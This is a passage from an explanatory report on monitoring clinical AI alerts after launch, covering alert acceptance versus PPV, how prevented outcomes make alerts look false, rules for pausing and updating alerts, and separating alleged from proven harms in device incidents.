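| Clinicians accept nearly every alert | They have stopped reviewing | The alerts are nearly always right | Acceptance compared with PPV |
| Answers within a second or two | They click to clear the screen | They examined the patient first | Bedside notes and earlier orders |
| More unanswered alerts | Alert fatigue or too few staff | Messages are not arriving | Delivery times |
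| Large differences between shifts | Some shifts lack time or support | Patients differ by time of day | A sample of similar patients |
| A sudden drop in alerts | A data feed has failed | Fewer sick patients | Missing inputs and patient numbers |

Comparing the acceptance rate with PPV can show whether clinicians are accepting false alerts. If the software raises 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct, and clinicians accept 132, they have accepted at least 92 false ones. As with override rates, the acceptance rate alone can't show this.

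Some signs are hard to interpret when there are few alerts. The example unit gets about 81 sepsis alerts in 30 days. If 10% normally go unanswered, it should expect about eight unanswered alerts. Chance alone would produce 14 or more in only about 3% of months, so 14 is a reasonable trigger for an inquiry. If the unanswered rate truly doubled, the count would reach 14 roughly three times in four. Each of three shifts would get only about 27 alerts a month, so the unit would have to combine several months before comparing shifts.

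None of these signs identifies patients who needed an alert and didn't get one. Abou Mrad and colleagues, who write about AI models that grade other AI systems, recommend that auditors review a random sample of the cases the software didn't flag, without seeing its output. The same method suits risk alerts, but missed patients are rare. In the invented table, 10 of the 865 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a random sample of 100 charts would include about one of them. The hospital should also review every patient who began treatment for sepsis without an alert, and report that group separately from the random sample.

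Researchers have not settled which results should trigger action, so the triggers above are starting points. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found only one guideline among 39 sources, and that guideline offered limited guidance on measures and statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* recommends studying this question and measuring alert fatigue and over-reliance alongside the usual accuracy figures.

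### When successful treatment makes an alert look false

An alert that led clinicians to prevent low blood pressure looks the same in the log as a false alert. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, 50 of which would be followed by low blood pressure without treatment, and misses five other episodes.

| | No treatment | Clinicians prevent 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by low blood pressure | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
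| Apparent PPV | 50% | 20% |
| Episodes without an alert | 5 | 5 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 91% | 80% |

The software looks worse as the team gets better at responding to its alerts, even though the software hasn't changed. A hospital that raised the alert threshold because of the 20% figure would lose useful alerts. Retraining the model on these records could also teach it not to flag patients like the 30 whose episodes clinicians prevented.

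Sepsis alerts can have the opposite problem because many studies identify suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a false alert prompts a physician to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, which would make the alert appear correct.

Leaving out every treated alert would bias the evaluation, because clinicians tend to treat the patients who look sickest. The alerts that remain would be the ones most likely to be false.

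The silent run gives a baseline before the alerts have influenced anyone, but it goes out of date. Continuing to hide a randomly chosen share of alerts after launch is more reliable, as the kidney-injury trial did for half its patients. If low blood pressure follows 50% of hidden alerts and 20% of visible ones, the PPV is about 50% and showing the alert prevents about 30 episodes per 100 alerts shown. Hiding alerts may withhold a benefit from patients, so it needs ethical review. It is easier to justify for an alert like HPI, which has not been shown to improve recovery, than for one that has reduced deaths in a trial.

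*AI as an intervention* also recommends causal off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed a different rule. This avoids hiding alerts, but it works only if the records capture why clinicians treated some patients and not others, and they often don't.

### Rules for pausing an alert

The hospital should agree on the rules before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the software. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise setting criteria in advance for returning to the previous version when clinical performance falls short. The rules below are a proposal for risk alerts.

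| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The software changes treatment without a clinician's approval | Pause everywhere at once |
| Alerts appear in the wrong patient's record | Pause everywhere at once |
| A data feed stops or delivers old values | Pause the alerts that use it |
| The vendor changes the software without notice | Restore the tested version, or pause until local tests are complete |
| An alert may have contributed to serious harm | Save the records; pause wherever the same fault could recur |
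| PPV or unanswered alerts stay outside the agreed limits for two months | Restrict the alert to units where it works, and find the cause |

Someone on duty must be able to pause the alert at any hour without committee approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives its oversight staff authority to restrict or suspend the software and to require changes. Restarting the alert should take longer than pausing it, because whoever restarts it should first have a written explanation of what went wrong, evidence of the repair and the results of a new test.

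Updates need the same care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each one as a controlled change, with its own version number, validation standards and approval. A hospital can keep a fixed set of old cases and run every new version on them. If the scores change, the software has changed, regardless of how the version is labeled. If they stay the same while live performance falls, the hospital should look for the cause in its patients, data and staff. A new screen or default answer calls for another simulation even if the model is identical.

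Pausing has a cost too, since some alerts have reduced mortality in trials. Staff need a way to work without the software:

- The screen should read "Sepsis alert off since 2 p.m. Assess patients as usual," so that nobody takes the silence as reassurance.
- Nurses return to a scheduled check with simple written criteria. In the operating room, an ordinary MAP alarm takes over from HPI.
- A named person goes through the alerts that were open at the time and hands each one to a clinician.
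- When the software restarts, it shows each patient's current status and doesn't send every alert from the gap at once.

Practicing this for a shift every few months would show whether the backup works. It would also give the hospital its own evidence on whether staff are losing the ability to recognize deterioration without help.

### How many hospitals do this

There is little published evidence that hospitals keep checking the software once it is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch.

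The twelve studies in Yesil's review don't describe any monitoring after launch, but this doesn't establish that monitoring was "entirely absent", as Yesil concludes. A study may not mention oversight that the hospital has, especially if the researchers wrote it soon after launch. Twelve studies also can't represent all hospitals. At Kaiser Permanente, for example, remote nurses follow up on the alerts as part of the system's normal operation. Still, a hospital looking for a published example of such monitoring to copy would have found none in those studies.

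Broader reviews report similar findings. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found repeated calls for named owners, feedback channels and rules for retiring software, but limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice. Two thirds of the sources in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulation studies.

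*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking for an AI agent built into the health record. Continuous checking is therefore feasible, at least for an organization with the staff to build it, but the paper doesn't show whether the same arrangement would catch clinicians who accept false risk alerts.

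### Incidents: what is alleged and what is known

The FDA has received reports of problems in operations that used AI-assisted surgical navigation, which shows surgeons where their instruments are relative to the patient's anatomy. In each report, someone connected the device with a problem, but that doesn't establish that the device caused it, let alone that the AI did.

When a surgeon using navigation software injures an artery, the software may have displayed the wrong position, the patient may have moved after the team aligned the system, or the surgeon may have misread a correct display. The injury may also be a known complication that would have happened anyway. A rise in reports after a manufacturer adds AI is a good reason to investigate, but it can also come from more operations or more publicity. To calculate a rate, investigators need the number of operations before and after the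 change, which reports alone don't provide.

An investigation should keep four claims apart, because each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The AI function was on | Device log and software version |
| Its output was wrong | Replay of the saved inputs, judged by experts who don't know how the case ended |
| The clinician relied on it | Screen recording, timings and an account taken soon afterward |
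| The reliance caused the harm | An assessment of what would probably have happened with correct output |

A lawsuit or a news report may assert all four when the records support only the first.

The Epic Sepsis Model is better documented. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines it alongside other cases, including IBM's Watson for Oncology and a risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it was based on costs. Independent tests showed that the first version of the sepsis model missed many patients and raised many false alerts, but not that any particular patient died because of it. To show that the model caused a death, an investigator would need to know what the clinicians saw and whether they would have acted sooner without the software.

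Agyei calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody clearly has the job of validating, monitoring or correcting a system. An incident quickly exposes this problem, because the vendor may have the model's inputs, the hospital may have the treatment record, and only the clinician may remember what was on the screen. The purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve and hand over its records after a serious event, and the hospital should name the person who will request them.
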